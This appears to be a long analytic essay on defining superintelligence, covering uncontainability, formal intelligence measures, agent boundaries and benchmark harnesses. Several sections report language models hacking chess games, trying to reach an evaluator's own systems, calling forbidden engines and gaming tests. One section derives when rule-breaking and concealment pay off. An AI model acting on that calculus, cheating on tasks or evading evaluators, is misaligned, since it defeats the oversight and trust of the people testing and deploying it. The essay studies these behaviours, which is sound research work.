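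An agent is usually uncontainable because it is smarter than the people watching it. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. But Arbital also describes a program that is less capable than people overall and still surprises them, because it searches a region of possibilities that they find awkward. In a stronger form of uncontainability, people wouldn't recognise the agent's strategy as a good one even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house would understand running river water over the walls, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know the physics behind it.

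### One chance in three

Some alignment researchers claim that almost all real-world domains are rich, or may be for all we know, because most things are connected to many others. To make this claim more precise, they say we should assign any superintelligence at least a one-in-three probability of being cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are as simple as those of a machine that only reports which statements have proofs in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics.

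One in three is a chosen minimum for a personal probability. It is not a measured frequency, since nobody has observed a superintelligence or counted the rich domains in a sample. The arguments for it would support one in five about as well.

Those arguments do support a probability well above zero. The physical argument is that everything interacts with everything else. Yudkowsky's example is that a pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon. But an interaction has to be large enough to exploit, and the pebble's pull is far too small to help anyone win a game of chess. These interactions mean we can't prove that a real domain is narrow, but it doesn't follow that a winning strategy lies outside the part we thought of.

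Precedents are better evidence. A search algorithm that was supposed to evolve a clock circuit once turned its transistors into a radio. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a model a cybersecurity test that had no solution because of a set-up mistake. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service and used it to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The attempt failed, but AISI acknowledged that it could have worked against less secure systems. Such stories can't show how often this behaviour occurs, because people retell the surprises and forget the thousands of runs in which nothing odd happened.

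Known science rules some things out. No chemist, however brilliant, can turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. But this limit applies only to that method, and a chemist who wants gold can buy it. A real domain would count as narrow if it allowed few enough actions to check one by one and if well-understood laws covered every way those actions could affect anything else. The proof-reporting machine comes close because it has almost no freedom in what it reports, but it would still have to run on a physical computer, which affects its surroundings by drawing power and giving off heat.

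The exact probability rarely matters. Suppose someone argues that a system is safe because people have thought of everything it could do. They can be at most two-thirds confident of that premise if the probability is one in three, and at most 99% confident if it is one in a hundred. Neither would be enough if the possible harm were catastrophic.

### When leaving the board pays

Even a superintelligence can only draw with a competent person at logical tic-tac-toe. Arbital suggests that a superintelligence might sabotage the other player in a real game that it strongly wanted to win.

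Suppose a win is worth 1 to the system, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Perfect play on the board gives a draw against a careful opponent, so it is worth 0. Suppose there is also some action off the board that wins with probability p and otherwise loses. Its expected value is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1,

which is greater than 0 once p exceeds 0.5. For a clumsy system with p = 0.2 the action is worth −0.6, so the system stays on the board and draws. For a more capable one with p = 0.9 it is worth 0.8, and the system leaves the board. Both systems want the same thing to the same degree. Someone who had watched only the clumsy one, for any number of games, would have seen a player that always followed the rules.

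Now let the system also attach a cost c to breaking the rules, either because it cares about them or because it expects a penalty. Leaving the board pays only if 2p − 1 − c > 0, that is, if

p > (1 + c) / 2.

A penalty of 0.5 raises the threshold to 0.75. With a penalty of 1, the system would need a probability above 1, so it never leaves the board, and the rules bind it as firmly as laws of physics would. But this holds only while the stakes stay the same. If a win were worth 10 and a loss −10, a penalty of 1 would put the threshold at 0.55. Better concealment also lowers the threshold if the system is penalized only when someone catches it.

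The formula also has to allow for games in which legal play leads to something other than a draw. If legal play has an expected value of V, the threshold becomes

p > (1 + V + c) / 2.

| What legal play leads to | Threshold with no cost | With a cost of 0.5 | With a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain loss (V = −1) | Any chance at all | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Certain draw (V = 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 | Never pays |
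| A win in 95% of games, otherwise a loss (V = 0.9) | 0.95 | Never pays | Never pays |

Greater ability can therefore make tampering less attractive, by raising V as the system gets better at chess, or more attractive, by raising p as it gets better at tampering. In tic-tac-toe, V cannot rise above 0 against a careful opponent, so further ability can only raise p. The incentive to tamper is greatest when the system expects to lose, or when the best result available through legal play falls short of its goal.

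All this assumes an agent that maximises its expected score and can estimate p fairly well. Experiments on current language models show how closely they behave like such an agent.

### Losing to a stronger chess engine

In early 2025 Palisade Research, which studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, tested language models in a situation similar to the one in the top row of the table. TIME reported that the researchers asked seven models to win against Stockfish, which plays far better chess than any of them. The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model and gave it a scratchpad, a text box in which it could reason before its next move.

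OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the chess game in 37% of trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%, both without a hint from the researchers. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of trials. In one losing position, it wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", and then altered the stored state of the game until its opponent resigned.

If o1-preview tried in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%, an attempt worked about one time in six, so p was roughly 0.16. That gamble would be foolish for a player who could have had a draw, but worth taking for one who was going to lose anyway, unless that player put a penalty of more than about 0.32 on breaking the rules. The behaviour fits the formula, although this doesn't show that the model calculated anything.

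The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often the models cheated. Klein reports in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never cheated at first, but did so in more than two-thirds of games once the researchers told them that Stockfish was "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion". Both phrases suggest that legal play will fail, which amounts to lowering V, though neither gives permission to cheat.

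The rates are approximate. Developers change their models without announcing it, and o1-preview hacked more often in preliminary tests, which the researchers excluded. R1's rate is probably too low because heavy demand during the study limited its reasoning time. OpenAI's newer o1 and o3-mini did not hack at all, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had blocked this one behaviour or changed the models more broadly.

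Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, objected to the word "cheating". López quotes him in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* as calling it wild anthropomorphism to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating when it uses the moves available to it, including rewriting the board. On this view, the models had never agreed to play logical chess, and the task boundary existed only in the researchers' minds. He has a point about the models' motives, but a prediction that o1-preview would follow the rules of chess because its task was chess would still have been wrong in more than a third of the trials.

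According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), the chess design has a different limitation. It shows what models do when honesty conflicts with success, so one shouldn't expect the same rates in games that a model can win fairly.

### Changing the prompt, the position and the model

Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, tried a similar test with tic-tac-toe. He described a half-finished game to three reasoning models. The opponent threatened to complete two diagonals and the model could block only one, so it was certain to lose to a perfect opponent if it played legally. The description included files that the model could edit, but these files did not exist. Malmqvist recorded which action each model said it would take.

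With V = −1 and no penalty for tampering, any chance of a successful edit is better than a legal move. Yet without a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the task), all three models chose a legal move every time. When the system prompt told them that they always find a creative way to win, they chose to edit a file 77.3% of the time. When it told them never to consider a move that would lead to losing, they quit the game 51% to 66% of the time, depending on the model. So a formula that contains only the score wrongly predicts what the models do without a system prompt. Perhaps the models attached a penalty to tampering that the "creative" prompt removed, or perhaps they weren't maximising anything. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and a model might act differently with real files.

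*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead gave AI agents a favourable position in chess or Go against another model, and left a clue that led to a game engine. The agents were supposed to choose their own moves, so trying to call the engine counted as cheating. Cheating rates ranged from very low to very high.

| Model | Board games with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
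| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% |

The agents started with an advantage, so an expected loss cannot explain these attempts. A strong engine may still have offered a better chance of winning than a good position alone, which would favour using it, at least for a model that saw no drawback in doing so. Unlike o1-preview, which crossed the task boundary, these agents exceeded only their authorised scope, as did the tournament system that used a rented server.

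Phan and colleagues also reran Dean Valentine's 2026 chess test, which prompted agents to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". They argue that the test left it unclear whether an agent could use an engine, a complaint much like Bergstrom's. When they replaced that sentence with one about demonstrating "chess ability with other players", cheating fell sharply.

GPT-6 Astra's record at chess shows how much depends on the set-up. In a small pilot, echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, it used the opponent's engine in 3 of 10 games. Echohive also cites a published study with a different design, in which 18 of 20 agents did so. Either rate should be quoted with a description of the test. In the pilot's other ten games, the prompt included a 95-word agreement about honesty and integrity that did not mention engines. None of those agents used the engine, and all of them lost. This result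 is encouraging but weak, because if three cheating runs were distributed at random among the twenty games, all three would fall in the ten without the agreement about one time in ten.

López suggested that the 2025 result would have been an alignment problem if the researchers had told the models to follow the rules and they had still broken them. Later researchers gave such instructions. Phan and colleagues added either "Don't cheat!" or a reminder to submit one's own work. Cheating often fell substantially but did not stop, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after the reminder. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) told models not to use the exploit available in each of eight test settings. The rate fell for every model except one that had started low, but it did not reach zero overall. Explicit rules seem to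 affect current models as a cost does in the formula, making violations rarer without ruling them out.

It is less clear whether more capable models break rules more often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning that trained them to reason. The rate of exploitation rose by 32% to 170% in relative terms. Some of the increase probably came from greater ability, since before this training the models often couldn't get far enough in the complicated settings to exploit them. Giving a model more room to reason raised the rate only slightly. Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer opportunities to cheat than three newer models did, and took fewer of those they found.

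AISI, however, found no clear link between capability and cheating when it ran five models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. All five tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI attributed much of the behaviour to how developers train their models, including alignment training. In the formula, ability changes p, and training can change c as well. Five models from two companies could easily differ enough in c to hide any effect of p. The claim that greater ability flips the choice holds when everything else stays the same, but commercial models never differ in ability alone.

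### Two rankings of the same systems

Three hypothetical systems play real tic-tac-toe against a careful person. System A plays perfectly and can only mark squares. System B loses one game in ten on the board and draws the rest, but its attempts to tamper work 90% of the time. System C plays perfectly and can tamper as well as B, but it attaches a penalty of 1 to breaking the rules.

| System | Expected score within the rules | Expected score by its most effective route | What it does |
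|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | Draws |
| B | −0.1 | 0.8 | Tampers |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | Draws |

C ties for first place with A if the definition means "optimal within the rules", and with B if it means "most able to bring about the outcome". The remaining system comes last in each case. An examiner who only watches the games can't tell A from C, because both draw every time. A definition based on what a system can do therefore needs to specify whether abilities the system never uses count.

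Whether the rules bind the system also affects the clause that exempts domains with a ceiling on performance. Exempting tic-tac-toe because nobody can do better than draw is correct for the logical game, but not for the real game, where B wins nine times out of ten. A drafter who includes the exemption has assumed that the rules bind the system, and should say so in the text.

"Within the rules" is easy to apply to chess, which has a rulebook, but harder to apply to persuasion, which doesn't. Most people would allow flattery and forbid blackmail, but they disagree about much of what lies between, such as exploiting grief the other person has mentioned. The drafter of a definition that covers such domains has to write the rules or accept that the definition measures results achieved by any means. Someone comparing intellects will usually want the ranking within the rules, but someone deciding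 what to guard against needs to know about B and C.

### Whether a superintelligence has to be open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, meaning roughly that it never runs out of new things to produce. They reason that because people and societies accumulate knowledge and technology through invention with no fixed end point, a system that outperforms everyone at a wide range of tasks must be able to do this too.

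Their definition involves an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, proofs or strategies. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is some T′ > T with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)],

so that something harder to predict always lies ahead for an observer who stops learning. It is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

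E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)],

so that seeing more artifacts always helps. A system is open-ended for that observer if it is both. A television that shows random noise fails because it offers nothing new once the observer has learned the distribution. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new distributions, it stays novel but is no longer learnable, since earlier channels tell the observer nothing about the next one.

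Open-endedness in this sense has little to do with whether rules bind a system. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because in training it kept finding strategies that surprised and beat human experts, who then improved by studying them. All those strategies followed the rules of Go. A program that tampers with the same file in the same way every time goes outside the boundary of its task but is not open-ended.

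It is also doubtful whether open-endedness should be a separate condition. If "virtually all domains" includes science and invention, a system that far outperforms people in them must already make new discoveries. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) discusses Hughes and colleagues alongside Genewein and colleagues, who view intelligence as a search and identify superintelligence with "super-creativity". Both positions reasonably make creativity central, but someone drafting a definition could do the same by listing invention among the domains.

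The dependence on an observer causes more trouble. A mouse could learn nothing from a series of new aircraft designs, an engineering student could learn a great deal, and a sufficiently knowledgeable alien might find nothing new in them. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a system would no longer be open-ended for human observers if its products became too complex for people to understand. If human inspectors were the observers, a system that got too far ahead of them would therefore stop counting as a superintelligence. The system might still count as open-ended with itself as the observer, but inspectors could hardly rely on its judgement.

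Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the same definition and conclude that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition. Whatever an observer knows today, the system will later produce artifacts that are less predictable. This unpredictability resembles cognitive uncontainability, but it comes from the system's continual novelty, whereas a chess program can be uncontainable to a novice without ever changing.

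Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that novelty and learnability don't require improvement, since an agent could keep producing new and learnable strategies forever without getting better at anything. They instead measure how much information about the environment an agent needs to reach a given expected reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep reaching rewards for which the information needed grows in proportion to time.

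The paper applies the definition to bandits, simple problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward. With a finite number of actions, N, the information requirement cannot exceed log N, so the environment is not open-ended. For a choice among nine squares, the limit is log 9, or about 2.2 using the natural logarithm. Infinitely many actions don't guarantee open-endedness either, because if their average rewards are independent of each other, the requirement grows no faster than the logarithm of time.

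For Zhu and Van Roy, open-endedness depends on what the environment offers, and a short fixed list of actions rules it out. If a definition of superintelligence required open-ended learning in their sense, operators could take a system outside the definition by restricting it to such a list, without changing its abilities.

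## Deciding what counts as the system and what as its environment

Operators can restrict a system's actions only if they know which parts of the machine belong to the system. The best-known mathematical definition of intelligence assumes that someone has already drawn the line between the system and its environment, and that nothing in the environment can modify the system.

### A score over every computable environment

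Legg and Hutter (2007) compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this phrase into a formula. In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two coins will show and earns a dollar for each correct guess. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, so whoever designs the environment sets the goal by choosing what earns a reward.

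The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π),

where the sum runs over every permitted environment μ. The terms are as follows.

- π is a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. A computer must be able to calculate these probabilities, and the rewards in one environment can never add up to more than 1.
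- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3. Agent A earns all the available reward in the simplest environment and none in the other two, and agent B does the reverse.

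| Environment | K | Weight | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **0.5** | **0.375** |
| **Average with equal weights** | | | **0.33** | **0.67** |

A leads although it succeeds in only one environment out of three. With equal weights, B would lead by two to one.

Legg and Hutter used unequal weights for two reasons. First, there are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same positive weight. Second, they appealed to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions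 in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters because, in the example comparing agents, the weights alone determine which agent is more intelligent.

The weights also fall so quickly as descriptions get longer that most tasks people care about barely affect the score. If the shortest description of a chess tournament took 1,000 bits, perfect play there would add at most 2^(−1000) to an agent's score. A system that far outperformed people at chess, law and medicine would therefore not score noticeably higher than they do unless the same abilities also helped it in much simpler environments. The same systems could rank quite differently under Bostrom's definition, which counts "domains of interest".

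Complexity also depends on the reference machine. Changing machines alters K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them, and Legg and Hutter expected this constant to be small for reasonable machines. But each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. If another machine gave the three environments complexities of 3, 1 and 2, A would score 0.125 and B 0.75, so a difference of two bits would reverse the ranking.

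Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops an approximation for practical tests. Even with an exact score, someone would still have to choose a threshold for superintelligence.

### An agent that nothing can touch

The formula fixes the form in which an agent and its environment exchange information but does not limit what the agent is made of. Legg and Hutter allow π to be a computer program, an uncomputable function or a person pressing buttons. An examiner could therefore count the language model alone as the agent, or include its harness, the opening book and the engineer. The formula would give each combination a score but would not determine which one should be called "the system".

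The agent may change its environment in any way its actions allow, since each new observation can depend on everything it has done. If the environment includes the file that stores the chess position, and the reward is the recorded result, overwriting the file earns the same reward as checkmate. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, imagined an agent rewarded when its camera shows smiling faces. A high-scoring agent would probably put a photograph of smiling people in front of the lens. The measure therefore counts results achieved by any method, unless the designer leaves that method out of the environment.

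*Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) points out that the agent can act only within the environment's given definition. Its actions can change the environment's state but not μ, the rule that determines what follows from each action.

Nothing in the environment can alter π either. If the tournament system deleted the file that contains its own model, it would stop playing. But π in the formula is a mathematical function, so it would continue to choose moves after the computer that was supposed to run it had stopped.

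Soares used a game to show what this leaves out. An agent faces a box of ten prizes and may take one. It can take all ten if it cracks the box open, but this requires an enormous calculation, and the box destroys its contents if it detects too much heat from the agent. The result depends on both the agent's answer and how hard its hardware worked to find it. No combination of agent and environment in the Legg-Hutter framework can represent this, because the framework assumes that an agent's thinking uses no resources and gives off no heat.

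Suppose a computer has a probability q of overheating during the calculation. Cracking the box then yields 10 × (1 − q) prizes on average, which is more than the single safe prize if q is below 0.9. The same program should take the risk on a well-cooled machine, where q might be 0.2, and decline it on a poorly cooled one, where q might be 0.95. A score for this game therefore has to apply to the program and the machine together.

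The theory's ideal agent also has trouble with a world that contains it. Hutter's AIXI gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score by considering all computable environments. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an environment that contains a second AIXI falls outside the class that the first one considers, so the proofs of its optimality no longer apply. Limiting the computation doesn't help much. Soares describes a predictor that considers only worlds that run for at most t steps per turn. Checking them all takes the predictor more than t steps, so it assigns zero probability to any world in which it exists.

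### Putting the agent back into the world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call agents such as AIXI "dualistic" because they exist outside their environment. An embedded agent is smaller than its environment and made of the same kind of parts. It can therefore improve itself by rearranging its parts. The world may also contain copies of it, in which case it may no longer have a well-defined channel for its inputs and outputs.

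The paper divides the subject into four problems: how such an agent should choose, how it can model a world bigger than itself, how it can trust a successor that may be smarter, and how it can keep its own parts from working against it. These problems clarify what an adequate theory would have to explain, but they don't provide a score for ranking two systems or setting a threshold.

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) proposes a measure of intelligence. It starts with an agent that must choose its actions within a fixed amount of time and memory, then moves the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can read or rewrite them. This step alone means that for every agent there is an environment that recognises its code, gives it no reward and gives all other agents the maximum reward. A definition that required superiority in every environment would therefore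 exclude every possible agent.

In the last step, the environment also does the agent's computing. Write π_t for the contents of the agent's part of the world at time t. The value of a history is

V(π₁…π_(t−1)) = Σ ρ(π_t | π₁…π_(t−1)) × [γ_t u(π₁…π_t) + V(π₁…π_t)],

where the sum runs over everything that π_t could be. The function ρ gives the probability that the world turns the history so far into π_t, u says how good the resulting history is, and γ_t sets how much time t counts. The most intelligent agent is the initial program π₁, of at most a given length, that leads to the highest value. Programmers choose that first program, and the world determines everything afterwards.

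Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent is a small square of cells containing a pattern that serves as its "heart". Unlike AIXI, this agent can die, because patterns moving in from outside can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to survive longest.

The drawback is that the line between agent and environment may blur or disappear as soon as the two interact. The heart may drift away from its original cells, or u may depend on the whole grid. The formula can rank programs before anyone starts them, but it doesn't help an inspector who arrives later decide which cells to inspect. Orseau and Ring also concede that their framework is a step backward for reasoning about narrow AI, because it hides the exchange of actions and observations.

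The framework also doesn't specify ρ, which has to describe the universe. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the framework includes no way to compute ρ, and Soares objects that anyone who could supply it would already have solved the problem of learning about the world. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) takes a related approach, in which the environment simulates the agent and serves as the reference machine for measuring complexity. This makes the choice of machine less arbitrary, but again requires knowing the environment first.

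*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) argues that rating software by itself is a mistake, because software does nothing until hardware interprets it. Bennett calls this separation of software from hardware "computational dualism", comparing it to Descartes' division between mind and body. His alternative has no separate agent. He starts with a set of possible states of the world and chooses an "abstraction layer", a finite vocabulary of facts about them, which might cover everything that can be true of one particular computer. He defines a task as a set of inputs together with the outputs that count as correct.

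In this framework, learning means choosing among the rules that fit the known examples. Bennett prefers the "weakest" rule, the one compatible with the largest number of statements in the vocabulary. Suppose a learner has seen a few bishop moves. "In these positions, make these moves" and "bishops move diagonally" may both fit, but the second is weaker because it also applies to positions the learner hasn't seen. Bennett reports that no other way of choosing rules lets a learner learn from fewer examples, and from this he derives an upper limit on intelligence within a given vocabulary. The result assumes that all tasks are equally likely, an assumption he can make because the vocabulary is finite. Legg and Hutter could not make it, and in the example with three environments it would have put B ahead of A.

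Bennett concludes that AGI will be safer but more limited than theorists have supposed. His argument supports the claim about limits better than the claim about safety, because the upper bound applies to a fixed abstraction layer, and a system that rents a server or acquires a new sensor changes that layer. Someone also has to choose the vocabulary, and choosing one for a single computer means drawing much the same line that the organiser of the chess tournament had to draw.

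### Whether a superintelligence must be able to rewrite itself

If the world can change an agent, the agent can presumably use the world to change itself. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) reports that theorists routinely treat self-modification as part of superintelligence. It argues that the strongest form of self-modification, in which the system can modify every part of itself, may undermine the system's identity.

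Perrier's argument uses three operators, or mathematical operations on a system's state. U updates the system, D distinguishes its parts, and R builds the system's description of itself from those distinctions. Two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result. If U and D commute, an update can change the system without disturbing the distinctions. Strong self-modification means that U disturbs every part that D distinguishes. The description the system forms after an update then generally differs from an updated version of its earlier description, so the system has no stable account of what it is. Perrier concludes that we can call it the same system only relative to some feature we have chosen to hold fixed.

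This conclusion does not follow from his definitions alone. A counterexample is a system with four parts whose self-description is D and whose update swaps the first part with the second and the third with the fourth. The update disturbs every part, so all his conditions for strong self-modification hold. But the first two parts, taken as a pair, remain the same pair after every update. The projector Π₁ + Π₂, which picks out this pair, commutes with U, D and R, as Perrier requires for unconditional identity.

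He also derives strong self-modification from "maximal adaptivity", the ability to change any component. A system with this ability need not change all its components at once, and it can keep track of itself by the parts it has left unchanged for now.

The usual definitions of superintelligence don't require any self-modification. Good's machine surpasses people at designing machines, but it could do this by building a successor and leaving itself unchanged. Bostrom defines superintelligence only by performance. Chojecki does require a system to keep revising itself or adding tools, but some part of it can stay fixed. Perrier finds that existing self-improving systems approach strong self-modification without reaching it. If a law banned only systems with no fixed part, a developer could avoid the ban by freezing one small module.

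It makes more sense to treat self-modification as something a superintelligence might do. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, starts with Bostrom's definition and argues that a designed superintelligence would eventually rewrite its own utility function. His example is a sliding-block puzzle worth 100 points minus one for each move, so the quickest solution, which takes two moves, earns 98. If the system can change its utility function so that every state is worth infinity, he expects it to do this and then sit idle.

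But the infinite value exists only under the new function. A system that judged the change by its current function would still count the puzzle as unsolved, so it would have no reason to make the change. Menezes also claims that by definition no human protection could stop a superintelligence from modifying itself. Bostrom's definition, however, requires only better thinking, which can't overcome every obstacle.

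A system that rewrites itself has to reason about its successors, which are part of its environment until it becomes one of them. *New paper* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises a formal study of this by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. In one logical model, an agent that reasons naively can put off an important task forever, because it can always expect a later version of itself to do it.

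Inspectors need to decide whether an updated system still counts as the one they approved. Perrier notes that for ordinary software the answer comes from outside the program, through version records, cryptographic checks and the institutions that keep them. A licence for an AI system can use the same means, as long as the system cannot edit the records.

### Finding the agent by changing the consequences

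Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, offer a method for drawing the line between a system and its environment. They define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently, and they use this definition to derive an algorithm that looks for agents in experimental data. People who analyse a system's safety often just assume a causal model of it, which the researchers warn can lead to mistakes if the model is wrong.

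If someone announced during the tournament that bishops now move like rooks, the opening book would give the same replies as before, so it is not an agent. A language model that read the announcement would probably change its play, so the system's boundary should include the model. An old chess engine would keep playing by the old rules until an engineer reprogrammed it. Legg and Hutter similarly wrote that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless without significant human intervention. By this test, Deep Blue alone is not an agent with respect to the rules of chess, but Deep Blue together with its engineers is.

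The answer therefore depends on how long the examiner waits and who may intervene in the meantime. The examiner can also find one agent inside another, since both the model alone and the model with its harness may adapt. The test narrows down where the boundary could go, but if two candidates remain, the examiner still has to choose between them.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a more technical objection. The algorithm needs a causal model that contains ordinary variables, such as a move and its result, and "mechanism" variables, which control how the ordinary ones behave. Nothing determines which variables count as mechanisms, and one can write essentially the same model with or without them, but the algorithm finds an agent in only one version. It also assumes the modeller already knows which variables represent what an agent wants. An inspector who relies on this method should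 publish the causal model along with the answer.

### One model with two scores

The choice of boundary can greatly change a result. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

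With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses context-management features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two best scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap remains when the settings match.

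| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort. Under a statute with a 90% threshold, the same model would be above the threshold in one harness and far below it in the other.

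OpenAI had described the cause two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness it examined discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI was testing its own product and benefits from the higher figure, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion.

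People who try the games don't forget their reasoning after every move, which is a good argument for counting memory as part of the system. ARC Prize's argument for the standard harness is also good. The harness treats models from all companies alike, and a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Comparing models requires using the same harness for all of them, but an analyst who wants to know what a deployed product can do should test it with the memory and tools that customers will get.

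Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that news reports widely compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra's best score in that harness was 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement, but part of the reported gap came from changing what counted as the system.

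The Legg-Hutter formula can treat a harness as part of the system or as part of the environment. In the first case, Astra with each harness is a different agent, because the two respond differently to the same history. In the second, one agent is acting in two environments. Both descriptions are consistent, so the formula can't be used to determine whether Astra's true score is 62.7% or 99.9%, and a definition has to specify the configuration it applies to.

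Whether to count tools that a system makes for itself as part of the system is a separate decision. A third harness let Astra run code, and Astra wrote map readers, planners and search programs for individual games. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human players had no code interpreter. If people would have been allowed to do the same, a program that Astra writes during a test is still evidence of its own ability, unlike an opening book that someone else puts on the disk.

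### Whether many cooperating agents are one system

Ten AI agents might each be far better than any person in one domain and useless in the other nine, with a small program called a router passing every question to the right agent. If the eleven programs count as one system, it outperforms people in all ten domains and may be a superintelligence. None of them meets the definition if they count as separate systems, because each agent excels in only one domain and the router can't answer questions itself.

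Neither the embedded theories nor the Legg-Hutter formula settles the choice between these descriptions. The formula puts no limit on what happens inside an agent, so all eleven programs could count as one π. The test in *Discovering Agents* is more useful. An examiner could change what the group's joint output brings about, for example by rewarding slow and careful answers instead of fast ones, and watch whether the agents reorganise their work. If each agent adjusts without regard to the others, there is less reason to treat the group as one agent.

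A company would pass this test too, because its staff reorganise when the market changes. A drafter who wants to count groups of AI agents as collective superintelligences, but not ordinary firms, has to state that distinction. It is hard to apply to a firm in which a few employees pass work between thousands of agents. If the employees only forward messages, they do the same job as a software router, and it would be odd to exclude the system from the definition because people do that job.

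If a definition counts interacting agents separately, a developer could evade it by splitting a forbidden system into permitted pieces. The definition would also miss abilities that appear only when the agents work together, as many did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. But if it counts agents as one system whenever they exchange messages, it could cover most of the internet and make nobody in particular responsible for it, because agents from different companies exchange messages all the time.

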